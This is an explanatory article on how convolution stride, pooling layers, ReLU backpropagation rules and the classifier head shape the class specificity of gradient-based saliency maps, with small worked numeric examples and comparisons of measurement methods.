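# How convolution stride and other architectural choices affect the class specificity of gradient-based saliency maps

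## Saliency maps, downsampling layers and how class specificity is measured

A saliency map is an image-shaped array of numbers that shows which pixels an image classifier's output depends on. Gradient-based methods start from the score that a neural network gives to one class, say "husky", and work backwards through the network to compute how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. People use the maps to check what a classifier relies on. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, added a small white square to the corner of every automobile picture in a training set, and the maps showed that the resulting network depended on the square.

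In some networks, each class has its own saliency map, as one would expect from a computation that starts from one class. In others, the same method produces almost the same map for "husky" and "tabby cat" on the same photograph. These networks differ in architecture, including the layers that shrink the image before the class scores are computed.

### From pixels to class scores

Most of these networks are convolutional. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, slides across the input (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products. The sums, arranged by position, form a feature map. A filter covers all the channels of its input, so a 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and it uses the same weights at every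 position. A layer usually has many filters, each with its own feature map.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows the convolution, keeping positive values and replacing negative ones with zero. A unit with a positive value is active, and the ReLU mask records which units were active for a given image.

Stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between applications. For an input of width i, a filter of width k, p zeros of padding on each side and a stride of s, the output has width ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. A filter of width 3 on an input of width 5, with one zero of padding on each side, gives 5 outputs at stride 1 and 3 at stride 2. As Dumoulin and Visin point out, a stride of 2 gives the same result as a stride of 1 with every second output discarded, so which outputs are kept depends only on their position.

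Pooling layers also shrink feature maps. Max-pooling slides a window over each feature map and keeps the largest value in it, while average-pooling keeps the mean. For a 2×2 window with 1 and 7 in the top row and 3 and 2 in the bottom row, max-pooling outputs 7 and average-pooling outputs 3.25. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a classifier with strided convolutions in place of pooling. In *Striving for Simplicity*, they note that removing a pooling layer and increasing the stride of the preceding convolution amounts to pooling that always takes the top-left value, which is 1 in this example. With max-pooling, the position of the selected value depends on the image, and the record of which input was largest in each window is called the pooling switches.

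A layer's total stride is the product of all strides up to that layer, and it sets how coarse the layer's grid is. Five layers of stride 2 give a total stride of 32, which reduces a 224×224 pixel image to a 7×7 grid.

The last layers, known as the classifier head, turn the final feature maps into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 become probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006.

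### The class saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, define the map by starting from a classifier simple enough to read directly. Suppose the logit of class c is a weighted sum of the pixels, S_c(I) = wᵀI + b. Then the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels:

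w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I₀.

When a pixel's derivative is large, a small change to that pixel changes the logit a lot. One backward pass computes the derivatives for all pixels.

A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value of the three, so the map has one non-negative number per pixel. They differentiate the class's logit rather than its probability. Their reason, given for a companion method that generates an image to maximise a class's score, is that the probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

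Taking absolute values discards the sign of the gradient, which can hide differences between classes. Suppose that every pixel change that raises the "husky" logit lowers the "tabby cat" logit by the same amount. The two gradients are exact opposites, but their absolute-value maps are identical. Summing the three colour derivatives and keeping the sign would instead give maps that are negatives of each other. A result about "the gradient map" therefore depends partly on how the colour channels were combined into one number per pixel.

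### Three rules for the ReLU

The backward signal is the array of numbers passed from the logit back towards the image, and the propagation rule specifies how to pass it through each layer. The plain gradient computes the true derivative. Two well-known alternatives, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, handle convolutions and pooling as the plain gradient does and change only the step at the ReLU. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced DeconvNet. Springenberg and colleagues proposed guided backpropagation because DeconvNet gave poor pictures in their network without max-pooling. They call the output of both methods an imputed gradient, since neither is the derivative of anything in the network.

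*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) gives the three rules in a common form. Here y is the value that entered a ReLU unit on the forward pass, and R is the backward value that arrives at the unit from above. The example in the table has three units with y = (2, −1, 3), so the first and third are active. R is (0.5, 0.8, −0.1) for class A and (0.1, −0.6, −0.9) for class B.

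| Rule | Passes R on when | Class A | Class B | Cosine between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | y > 0 | (0.5, 0, −0.1) | (0.1, 0, −0.9) | 0.30 |
| DeconvNet | R > 0 | (0.5, 0.8, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | y > 0 and R > 0 | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0) | 1.00 |

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 when they are equal up to scale, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Under the plain gradient, the two classes remain clearly different. Under guided backpropagation, only one unit has a nonzero signal for either class, and the two signals are identical after rescaling for display. The numbers were chosen for illustration, and a three-unit example can't establish how a real network behaves. But it shows why comparisons between architectures have to hold the propagation rule fixed, since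 changing the rule alone can erase a difference between classes.

The backward signal can stop at an intermediate layer instead of continuing to the pixels. The layer where the map is computed is the read-out layer. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, weighting its feature maps by their averaged gradients and summing them into a coarse map. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, object to comparing such a map with one computed at the pixels, because explaining only the top of the network is much easier than explaining all of it. They instead evaluate every method at the same layers.

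### Measuring whether the map follows the class

The more a saliency map changes when one chooses a different class for the same image and network, the more class-specific it is. A map that stays nearly the same whichever class one chooses is class-general. Researchers have quantified class specificity in several ways.

The most direct way to measure class specificity is to compute maps for two classes and compare them pixel by pixel. Nie and colleagues pick two logits at random for each image, scale the maps, take the Euclidean distance between them (the square root of the summed squared differences) and average over 10,000 ImageNet images. Cosine similarity measures nearly the same thing but doesn't depend on scale. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) starts the backward pass from two random vectors instead of two classes and computes the cosine between the two signals at each layer to track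 whether they converge. A cosine near 1 means that the starting point barely affects the signal's direction.

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, compare two saliency maps for each image, one for the class the network gives the highest probability and one for the class it gives the lowest. They use 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and a rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from weakest to strongest and ignores their exact values. They want a correlation near zero because they reason that the least likely class is not in the picture, so its map should be uninformative. A strongly negative correlation misses that target, but it still means that the map depends on the class, since the order of the pixels has reversed.

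Structural similarity (SSIM) is an image-processing score that compares two images patch by patch in brightness, contrast and pattern. *When Explanations Lie* uses it to compare the saliency map for the true class with the map for a random class.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compare the strongest 5% of pixels in the saliency maps for the two classes that the network finds most likely. They compute the share of these pixels that the two maps have in common. A method passes if a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test shows that the median overlap is below 50%. They call this threshold lenient, and a method with a median overlap of 45% can indeed pass.

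These studies also differ in which classes they compare, and that matters as much as the formula. Two random ImageNet classes are usually both absent from the image. The two most likely classes are often closely related, such as two breeds of terrier, and a network may really use the same fur and ears for both. Williamson and colleagues expect the maps for an airplane and a barbell to differ more than those for a terrier and a poodle. High overlap between the maps for two terriers is therefore weak evidence of a fault, while the same overlap for an airplane and a barbell is much stronger evidence.

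Another kind of test uses images in which the location of each class is known in advance. The grid test, which Rao and colleagues call the Grid Pointing Game, tiles n×n images of different classes into one large picture and computes the map for one of the classes. The score is the sum of the positive values in that class's tile divided by the sum of the positive values in the whole map. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 1/n², or 0.25 for a 2×2 grid. Rao and colleagues use only images that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence, so that each tile holds strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

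The grid test has a weakness, which they also point out. If two tiles show different breeds of dog, the logit for one breed may respond to the other dog as well. A map that correctly marks both dogs then scores lower. They fix this by passing each tile through the network separately and giving it its own classifier head, so that no other tile can influence its logits. That version measures whether the map marks only what the network could have used, which is closer to faithfulness than to class specificity.

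FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images assembled from known parts, makes it possible to apply the same idea to a single object. *ConEx* (2026) describes the FunnyBirds target-sensitivity protocol, in which the experimenter picks two classes for each bird. Each class shares exactly two parts with the bird, and the two pairs have no part in common. For example, one class might share the beak and wings, and the other the eyes and tail. The beak and wings should then have higher importance in the first class's map than in the second's, and the eyes and tail should have higher importance in the second's. The score is the fraction of these comparisons that come out as expected.

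### Different pixels, same dog

The measures above fall into two groups that can give conflicting results. Some measure pixel-level difference, which is how much two classes' maps differ pixel by pixel, including noise. Others measure region-level difference, which is how much the maps highlight different objects or areas.

Take a strip of eight pixels, four on a dog and four on grass. The signed gradients for two classes are:

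- class A: dog (9, −9, 9, −9), grass (1, 1, −1, −1)
- class B: dog (9, 9, −9, −9), grass (1, −1, 1, −1)

The cosine between the two maps is exactly 0, so by that pixel-level measure they are unrelated. But both put 90% of their total magnitude on the dog, so they don't differ at the region level, and anyone looking at them would see a speckled dog in each.

Two saliency maps can also have a high cosine similarity even though each favours the correct class. For example, both maps might respond strongly to the edges of a room, with a strength of 10, and weakly to a dog and a cat in it. The "dog" map has a strength of 2 on the dog and 1 on the cat, and the "cat" map has the reverse. Each map favours the correct animal by a factor of two, but their cosine similarity is 0.99 because they share the much stronger response to the edges.

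Noise is the more common problem because plain gradient maps are noisy. The next table gives each measure's score for two identical maps and for two maps of pure, unrelated noise with positive and negative values.

| Measure | Two identical maps | Two unrelated noise maps |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, maps scaled to length 1 | 0 | about 1.4 |
| Cosine or rank correlation | 1 | about 0 |
| Structural similarity | 1 | about 0 |
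| Overlap of the top 5% of pixels | 100% | about 5% |
| Grid test, 2×2, averaged over the four classes | 0.25 | about 0.25 |
| Target sensitivity on FunnyBirds | 0 | about 0.5 |

Pure noise would count as highly class-specific under the measures in the first four rows. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves a version of this for structural similarity: as long as the two maps are not negatively related within patches, the expected score is lowest when they are statistically unrelated. The theorem concerns a test that compares two networks, but the formula is the same when the two maps belong to two classes. The grid test is better because noise and a class-general map both score at the level of a uniform map, so a high score requires a real shift from one area to another.

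*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) shows a clear region-level difference between classes. It searches for the smallest sufficient set of pixels twice on the same scene, changing only the target class, and the two masks cover visibly different parts of the scene. The method is not gradient-based, but the result is a fair picture of what most people mean by a class-specific map. A large distance or low cosine similarity between gradient maps is much weaker evidence of such a difference.

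### Three properties that class specificity is not

Class specificity is how much a saliency map changes when the class changes, whereas noise is visible in a single map. A noisy map may still shift from the dog to the cat when the class changes, and a clean one may stay the same. Nie and colleagues set out to explain why plain gradient maps look noisy but vary with the class, while guided backpropagation maps look crisp but hardly vary.

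Faithfulness is how well a map predicts the change in the model's output when the marked pixels are removed or inserted. The usual tests delete or insert pixels in order of importance and measure the resulting fall or rise in the class's probability. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, observe that such tests do not measure whether a map distinguishes a class from a similar one, as in "why husky?" versus "why husky and not shih-tzu?". Blacking out the whole dog will lower the score of both breeds, so a map of the whole dog can do well on deletion for either. A faithful map may even have to be class-general, because if two logits depend on the same pixels, accurate maps of both must mark the same pixels.

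In a well-known check, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replace a network's trained weights with random ones and see whether the saliency map changes. Williamson and colleagues distinguish this from their own test, because it compares maps across models while theirs compares maps across classes within one model. Rebuffi and colleagues also test sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to class separately. A map can depend on the weights without depending on the class. For example, if someone used a single feature map from the middle of the network as a saliency map, random weights would scramble it, so it would pass Adebayo's check, but it would be identical for all classes.

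### What is left once the rule is fixed

For a given image, the plain gradient is backpropagated through the same filters, ReLU masks and pooling switches for every class, so only the signal that leaves the classifier head differs between classes.

The gradient of class A's logit with respect to the pixels is Jᵀv_A, where v_A is the gradient of that logit with respect to the last feature maps and J is the matrix of derivatives of those feature maps with respect to the pixels. The pixel gradient for class B is likewise Jᵀv_B, so the difference between the two is Jᵀ(v_A − v_B). Class information can therefore be lost in two places. The head may produce nearly the same gradient for both classes, or the layers below it may shrink the difference between the two gradients relative to what they have in common.

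The head sets v_A and v_B, while strides, pooling and ReLU masks all shape J. The read-out layer determines how much of J the signal passes through. It is still unclear how much each of these contributes, and whether replacing a strided convolution with a pooling layer is enough by itself to turn a class-specific map into a class-general one.

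## What strides and pooling do to the gradient on its way back

A downsampling layer makes two classes' maps more alike when it shrinks the difference between their signals relative to what the signals share. The effect of a single layer can be calculated directly, and small examples are enough to show what can happen. The counts, maps and cosines in these examples are derived from the layers' definitions, not measured in experiments, and they apply to the plain gradient.

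### A strided convolution in reverse

A convolution computes weighted sums, so one can write it as multiplication by a matrix C, with a row for each output and a column for each input pixel. Dumoulin and Visin point out that the backward pass multiplies by the transpose of C, so the same weights serve in both directions. Take a row of five pixels and a filter with weights x, y and z that moves at stride 2 without padding. It has two outputs, and the rows of C are (x, y, z, 0, 0) and (0, 0, x, y, z). If the backward values at the two outputs are a and b, the five pixels receive

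(ax, ay, az + bx, by, bz).

In *CS 4803 / 7643*, a deep learning course at Georgia Tech, Batra uses this example to introduce the operation, called transposed convolution. Each backward value places a scaled copy of the filter over the pixels. The copies are two pixels apart because the stride is 2, and they add up where they overlap. Some researchers call the operation "deconvolution", but Dumoulin and Visin advise against the word because the operation does not undo the convolution.

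For a filter with weights w₀ to w₍ₖ₋₁₎ and a stride of s, the gradient at pixel i is

Gᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ · w₍ᵢ₋ₛⱼ₎,

where gⱼ is the backward value at output j and any weight outside the filter counts as zero. The index i − sj always leaves the same remainder as i when one divides it by s. The pixels therefore fall into s groups by position, and each group only ever meets its own subset of the weights. In the example, the first, third and fifth pixels meet x and z, while the second and fourth meet only y. An image has s² such groups, one for each combination of row and column position. At stride 1 there is a single group, and every pixel away from the border meets every weight.

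Dumoulin and Visin also describe this operation as inserting s − 1 zeros between neighbouring backward values and then proceeding as if the stride were 1. For a stride of 2, (a, b) becomes (a, 0, b). The zeros mark the positions of outputs that a stride-1 convolution would produce but the strided one skips.

A stride can also leave pixels at the edge without any gradient. For example, a filter of width 3 and stride 2 applied to six unpadded pixels covers only the first five, so the sixth has a gradient of zero for every class.

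### Two causes of the checkerboard pattern

Since different weights apply to each group of pixels, the gradient often shows a checkerboard pattern, a regular grid of strong and weak values. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, studied this pattern mainly in networks that generate images, which use transposed convolutions to enlarge small feature maps. They note that the gradient of an ordinary strided convolution involves the same operation, so it can show the same pattern. The pattern has two causes, and a layer can have either one without the other.

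One cause is that a filter covers some pixels more often than others whenever its width is not a multiple of the stride. In one dimension at stride 2, a filter of width 7 covers pixels alternately 4 and 3 times, a filter of width 3 covers them alternately 2 times and 1 time, and a filter of width 1 skips every second pixel. If every weight and every incoming gradient value is 1, a width-3 filter applied at three positions with stride 2 gives the input pixels gradients of (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1).

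In two dimensions, the row and column counts multiply. A 3×3 filter at stride 2 covers some pixels four times, some twice and some once, and Odena and colleagues give this factor of four as an example of how the imbalance grows in images. The factor applies when all the contributions have the same sign. If the weights are independent and average to zero, the contributions partly cancel and the typical gradient size grows with the square root of the count, so the strongest group is about twice as strong as the weakest.

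The other cause is unequal weights. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a simple example. They apply a 2×2 filter to a 16×16 image at stride 2, with weights 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row, and compute the gradient of the sum of all outputs. The filter covers every pixel exactly once, but the bottom-right pixel of each 2×2 block is multiplied by −1. The gradient is therefore a regular grid, with −1 at those pixels and 1 at the other three in each block.

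Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs*, state that a filter avoids the pattern exactly when it is the convolution of an s×s block of equal weights with some other filter. In one dimension, this means that the weights applied to each group of pixels must add up to the same total. At stride 2, the filter (1, 2, 1) meets this condition even though coverage is uneven, because the weights are 1 + 1 for one group and 2 for the other. The filters (1, 1, 1) and (3, 1) do not.

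A network could in principle learn filters that meet the condition, but Kinoshita and Kiya consider it difficult for training to achieve this exactly, and Odena and colleagues report that image generators struggle to do so. Odena and colleagues also found that generators with even coverage often learn weights that cause similar but milder patterns, so even coverage does not guarantee a clean gradient.

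Both research groups that work on the gradient itself remove the pattern by averaging. Kinoshita and Kiya insert a fixed averaging layer before the strided convolution. This makes the combined filter pass the test, and it removed the grid from the gradient of a small trained classifier. Herdt and colleagues test three remedies, one of which changes only the backward pass. It averages four copies of the gradient, shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction. In their 2×2 example, this gives (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 at every pixel. The result is smoother but is no longer the derivative of the network's output.

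That matters because the checkerboard in a plain gradient is not a calculation error. Odena and colleagues object that the network's output depends much more on some pixels than on their neighbours for no good reason. But the output does depend on them that way, at least for very small changes to the pixels, so a speckled map can be accurate.

### From one layer to a whole network

A stride-2 layer deep in a network leaves a grid pattern in the gradient of a coarse feature map, so the grid is wider when it reaches the pixels. In a network with five such layers, the grids can be spaced 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart. Odena and colleagues found that the patterns from stacked layers in image generators often compound, while stride-1 convolutions dampen them. A classifier's stride-1 layers should likewise soften the grids from the strided layers above them. But if the first layer is strided,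 no later step softens its grid, because the gradient passes through that layer last.

Odena and colleagues saw signs of this in generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a discriminator, a second network trained to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns from the gradient that passes back through the discriminator to the image. When the discriminator's first layer was a stride-2 convolution, the generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. The pattern was very mild when the first layer was an ordinary convolution.

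They saw the effect of the grid's fixed position in DeepDream, a technique that repeatedly alters an image to strengthen a network's response. The artefacts were severe when the image stayed in the same position. Shifting the image between steps reduced them, as expected if each pixel keeps changing groups.

Classifiers differ considerably in how evenly their layers cover the image. ResNet is a family of convolutional networks with shortcut connections that carry a block's input around the block. ResNet-50 begins with a 7×7 convolution and a 3×3 max-pooling layer, both at stride 2, according to *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). *No More Strided Convolutions or Pooling* (2022) counts four stride-2 convolutions and one stride-2 max-pooling layer in both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, for a total stride of 32.

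In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Liu, Mao and colleagues changed ResNet step by step to resemble a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, starts with a 4×4 convolution at stride 4. Its three later downsampling layers are 2×2 convolutions at stride 2, as *Convolutions and More as Einsum* (2023) lists for the ConvNeXt-base version. ConvNeXt also has a total stride of 32, but none of its downsampling filters overlap. The patch layer of a vision transformer is also a convolution, which *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) describes as p×p at stride p, with p = 16 by default. Liu and colleagues mention 14 as another common size.

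| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Coverage along one axis | Coverage in an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, first convolution | 7 | 2 | 4 or 3 | 16, 12 or 9 |
| ResNet, 3×3 downsampling convolution | 3 | 2 | 2 or 1 | 4, 2 or 1 |
| ResNet, 1×1 downsampling convolution | 1 | 2 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |
| ConvNeXt, first layer | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt, later downsampling layers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
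| Vision transformer, patch layer | 14 or 16 | 14 or 16 | 1 | 1 |

The 1×1 convolutions are the extreme case. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that only a quarter of the input pixels receive any gradient from such a layer at stride 2. How much this matters depends on the version of ResNet-50. In the design that He and colleagues start from, both paths of a downsampling block begin with a 1×1 convolution at stride 2. Both read the same positions, so the gradient is exactly zero at the other three-quarters of the block's input, whatever the class.

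According to its documentation, the *resnet50* in the PyTorch software library instead moves the stride to the 3×3 convolution of the main path, which reaches every position. The shortcut still has a 1×1 convolution, but it reads exactly the positions that the 3×3 filter covers only once, so adding the two paths changes the coverage from 4, 2, 2 and 1 to 4, 2, 2 and 2. These numbers count routes and don't measure their strength, so a shortcut with large weights could still produce a strong grid.

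ResNet-D, a variant by He and colleagues, goes one step further. It puts a 2×2 average-pooling layer with stride 2 before the shortcut's 1×1 convolution and sets the convolution's stride to 1. They made this change to stop discarding information, and it improved accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. It also makes the shortcut pass Kinoshita and Kiya's test, because the combined filter is a 2×2 block of equal weights.

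Accuracy is a poor guide to these patterns, though. When Liu and colleagues replaced ResNet's first layers with the 4×4 convolution, uneven coverage became even, but accuracy only rose from 79.4% to 79.5%. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* replaced the patch layer with a stack of 3×3 convolutions at stride 2. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 percentage points, and coverage became uneven.

In a patch layer with 16×16 filters at stride 16, the pixels fall into 256 groups, and each group is multiplied by a single weight from each filter. The gradient within a patch is a weighted sum of the filters, so it looks only as smooth as they do. Graham, El-Nouby and colleagues (2021) found in *LeViT* that the patch filters of a trained vision transformer resemble the smooth edge and colour filters of convolutional networks. They suspect that training on slightly shifted copies of the images is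 the reason. Even with smooth filters, nothing makes the gradient continuous from the last column of one patch to the first column of the next, so it can jump every 16 pixels.

### Max-pooling and average-pooling in reverse

Pooling layers have no weights, and their backward passes are simpler. Suppose a backward value of 8 arrives at the output of the earlier 2×2 window, which has 1 and 7 in the top row and 3 and 2 in the bottom row.

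| Layer | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 0, 8 | 0, 0 |
| Average-pooling | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Always taking the top-left value | 8, 0 | 0, 0 |

Max-pooling passes the whole gradient to the largest input, because a small change to any of the other three inputs would not change the maximum. Average-pooling passes a quarter of the gradient to each input. The last row of the table shows the effect of the stride itself in a strided convolution.

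Max-pooling and striding both leave three-quarters of the positions empty. A stride always leaves the same positions empty, while in max-pooling the position of the maximum varies between windows and channels. Max-pooling should therefore produce a more irregular speckle, and Odena and colleagues attribute a less organised pattern in their DeepDream images to it. The pooling windows still lie on a regular grid, however, and *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear checkerboard after max-pooling in a ResNet-50 and a weaker one after average-pooling.

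Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient deconvolutional networks* shows what information about the image each layer's backward pass uses. A convolution uses none, since its weights are fixed. A ReLU uses its mask, and a max-pooling layer uses its pooling switches. Both records exist before anyone chooses a class. The paper also points out that, once the image is fixed, the true backward pass of every layer is linear in the signal from the layer above, so if class A's signal is twice class B's at one layer, it is still twice class B's at the pixels.

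Within a channel, max-pooling therefore sends the "husky" and "tabby cat" gradients to the same winning positions, so the two maps have gaps in the same places. The maps can still be class-specific because the values at those positions can differ, with a strong positive gradient for one class and a strong negative gradient for the other.

### Two classes through one filter

Suppose a layer has two outputs, and the gradient arriving at them is (2, 1) for class A and (1, 2) for class B. The cosine between the two gradients is (2·1 + 1·2)/5 = 0.8. The next table shows the result of passing both through a filter of width 2.

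| Filter | Stride | Class A at the pixels | Class B at the pixels | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | (6, 2, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 6, 2) | 0.80 |
| (3, 1) | 1 | (6, 5, 1) | (3, 7, 2) | 0.89 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | (6, −2, 3, −1) | (3, −1, 6, −2) | 0.80 |
| (3, −1) | 1 | (6, 1, −1) | (3, 5, −2) | 0.66 |

At stride 2 the copies of the filter don't overlap, so the cosine between the classes' gradients stays at 0.8 whatever the weights are. At stride 1 the copies overlap by one pixel, and the cosine rises with one filter and falls with the other.

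Splitting the signals into a shared part (their sum) and a difference shows why. The sum is (3, 3) and the difference is (1, −1), so the squared length of the sum is 9 times that of the difference (18 against 2). With the filter (3, 1) at stride 1, the sum becomes (9, 12, 3) and the difference (3, −2, −1). Neighbouring copies reinforce each other in the sum and partly cancel in the difference, so the ratio rises from 9 to about 17. With (3, −1) the reverse happens, and the ratio falls to about 5.

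The general rule comes from the matrix C. The product of the two classes' maps is g_Aᵀ C Cᵀ g_B, so everything depends on C Cᵀ. Its entry for two outputs that lie d steps apart is

Σₘ wₘ · w₍ₘ₊ₛd₎,

the product of the filter with a copy of itself shifted by sd pixels. If the filter is no wider than the stride, the shifted copy never overlaps the original, all entries off the diagonal are zero, and the layer multiplies every product by the same number. Angles then stay as they were. If the filter is wider than the stride, a positive entry strengthens whatever neighbouring outputs have in common, and a negative entry strengthens the contrast between them.

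Smooth filters, whose neighbouring weights have the same sign, tend to give positive entries at short distances, while filters that detect fine edges tend to give negative ones. Either kind can merge or separate classes, depending on the signals. If the backward signal is (2, −1) for class A and (1, −2) for class B, their cosine is again 0.8, but the shared part now alternates in sign. At stride 1, the filter (3, 1) then lowers the cosine to 0.66, and (3, −1) raises it to 0.89.

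The same rule applies to pooling. With non-overlapping windows, max-pooling sends each gradient value to a different pixel, and average-pooling spreads each value over pixels that no other value reaches. Both preserve the angle between two classes' gradients within a channel. With overlapping windows, one pixel can be the maximum in several windows, and it then receives the sum of their gradient values. If one pixel is the maximum in both windows of the example, it receives 2 + 1 = 3 for class A and 1 + 2 = 3 for class B, which erases the difference between the classes. This can happen in ResNet's 3×3 max-pooling layer, where one pixel can be the maximum in up to four windows.

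The usual alternative to a strided convolution is a stride-1 convolution followed by pooling. In the backward pass, both send the signal through the same stride-1 filter, and they differ only in where the downsampling step places the signal before it reaches that filter. The next table uses pooling windows of width 2 and the original signals, (2, 1) and (1, 2).

| Downsampling step | Class A's signal before the filter | Cosine after filter (3, 1) | Cosine after filter (3, −1) |
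|---|---|---|---|
| Stride 2 | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Max-pooling, winners far apart | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Max-pooling, winners side by side | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Average-pooling | (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The stride doesn't change how similar the gradients for different classes are here, because it keeps the copies of this narrow filter from overlapping. Pooling can make the copies overlap, which makes the gradients more or less similar depending on the weights. So the arithmetic of a single layer gives no general reason to expect pooling to make maps class-general or strides to make them class-specific. With a filter of width 3, as in many ResNet layers, copies overlap even at stride 2, so the stride can also change how similar the gradients are.

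The comparison also holds the weights and the incoming signals fixed. Replacing a layer and retraining the network changes both, and these changes could easily have a larger effect than the layer itself.

Removing a checkerboard also changes the cosine. The maps (6, 2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 6, 2) alternate between strong and weak pixels. The one-dimensional version of Herdt and colleagues' backward-pass remedy averages each map with a copy shifted by one pixel, wrapping around at the end, which gives (3.5, 4, 2.5, 2) and (2.5, 2, 3.5, 4). In this example, the averaging reduces the noise but also makes the two classes' maps more alike at the pixel level, raising their cosine from 0.80 to 0.87.

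### What changes with many channels

Real layers have many channels, and a convolution mixes them. Suppose a layer has two output channels at a single location. The gradient for class A is 1 in the first channel and 0 in the second, and the gradient for class B is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so their cosine is 0. If the two channels have the filters (3, 1) and (3, −1), the gradients that reach the pixels are these same two patterns, and their cosine is 0.8. No neighbouring positions overlap here, so the gradients become similar only because the filters are similar. With perpendicular filters, such as (3, 1) and (−1, 3), the cosine would have stayed at 0.

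The guarantee for non-overlapping filters therefore fails when there is more than one output channel, unless all the filters are perpendicular and equally long. It still holds for non-overlapping max-pooling and average-pooling, which treat each channel separately and so preserve the cosine over the whole stack of channels. If the plain gradient loses class specificity in a network with such pooling layers, the loss must occur in other layers, though the positions that max-pooling selects can affect how much is lost in the next convolution on the way back.

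When a layer has more outputs than inputs, the backward pass unavoidably loses some gradient information. ConvNeXt-base's first layer turns each 4×4 patch, which holds 48 colour values, into 128 channels. The backward pass reduces 128 gradient values to 48, so at least 80 independent directions are lost in every patch. If two classes' gradients at the layer's output differ only along those directions, their gradients at the pixels are identical.

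ResNet-50 has the same problem in a milder form. For a 224×224 image, the output of its first max-pooling layer has 64 channels of 56×56 values, or 200,704 in total, while the image has only 150,528. The gradient therefore loses at least 50,176 directions on its way back to the image. We can't tell from these counts whether the lost part contains class information. Reading the gradient at a layer above the first convolution avoids this particular loss.

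The mixing can accumulate over many layers until the signals of all classes point in nearly the same direction. Whether that happens depends on the weights and masks of all the layers, not just the downsampling ones.

### Absolute values and a grid that all classes share

Most saliency maps show absolute values, so they don't show a checkerboard in which the gradients differ only in sign. In Herdt and colleagues' example, every pixel has a gradient of 1 or −1, so the absolute values are uniform.

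A grid of strong and weak pixels survives and is common to all classes, so it can make their maps rank pixels similarly in absolute value. Suppose the gradient is (2, 1) for class A and (−1, 2) for class B, which gives a cosine of 0. At stride 2, the filter (3, 1) turns these gradients into (6, 2, 3, 1) and (−3, −1, 6, 2), whose cosine is still 0. But their absolute values, (6, 2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 6, 2), have a rank correlation of 0.6. With the flat filter (1, 1), the absolute values would be (2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 2), with a rank correlation of −1, so the increase comes entirely from the grid.

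A fixed grid has a similar but limited effect on other pixel-level measures. Two unrelated maps share about 5% of their strongest 5% of pixels. If a grid confines the strongest pixels of every map to the same quarter of the image, the expected overlap rises to 20%. This is still far below the 50% threshold that Williamson and colleagues use, so a fixed grid alone would not make a method fail their test.

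The grid has almost no effect at the region level. A dog and a cat in the same photograph each cover many repetitions of it, so it scales each animal's total weight by about the same factor. If the "dog" map puts twice as much weight on the dog as on the cat, the grid leaves that ratio roughly unchanged. Scores on the grid test of tiled images therefore also stay roughly the same.

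## How the class score and the last layers set the class signal

A backward pass for "husky" starts with a list of numbers that has a 1 for "husky" and a 0 for every other class. The last layer of most classifiers is linear, which means that the logit of class c is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant. The first backward step therefore turns the list into w_c, the row of weights for class c. The plain gradient at the pixels is

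g_c = Mᵀw_c,

where M contains the derivatives of the last layer's inputs with respect to the pixels. Like the matrix J for the layers below the head, M is the same for every class.

The difference between the maps for classes A and B therefore can't be longer than the length of w_A − w_B times the largest factor by which Mᵀ stretches any vector. Two classes with the same weights have the same map in any architecture.

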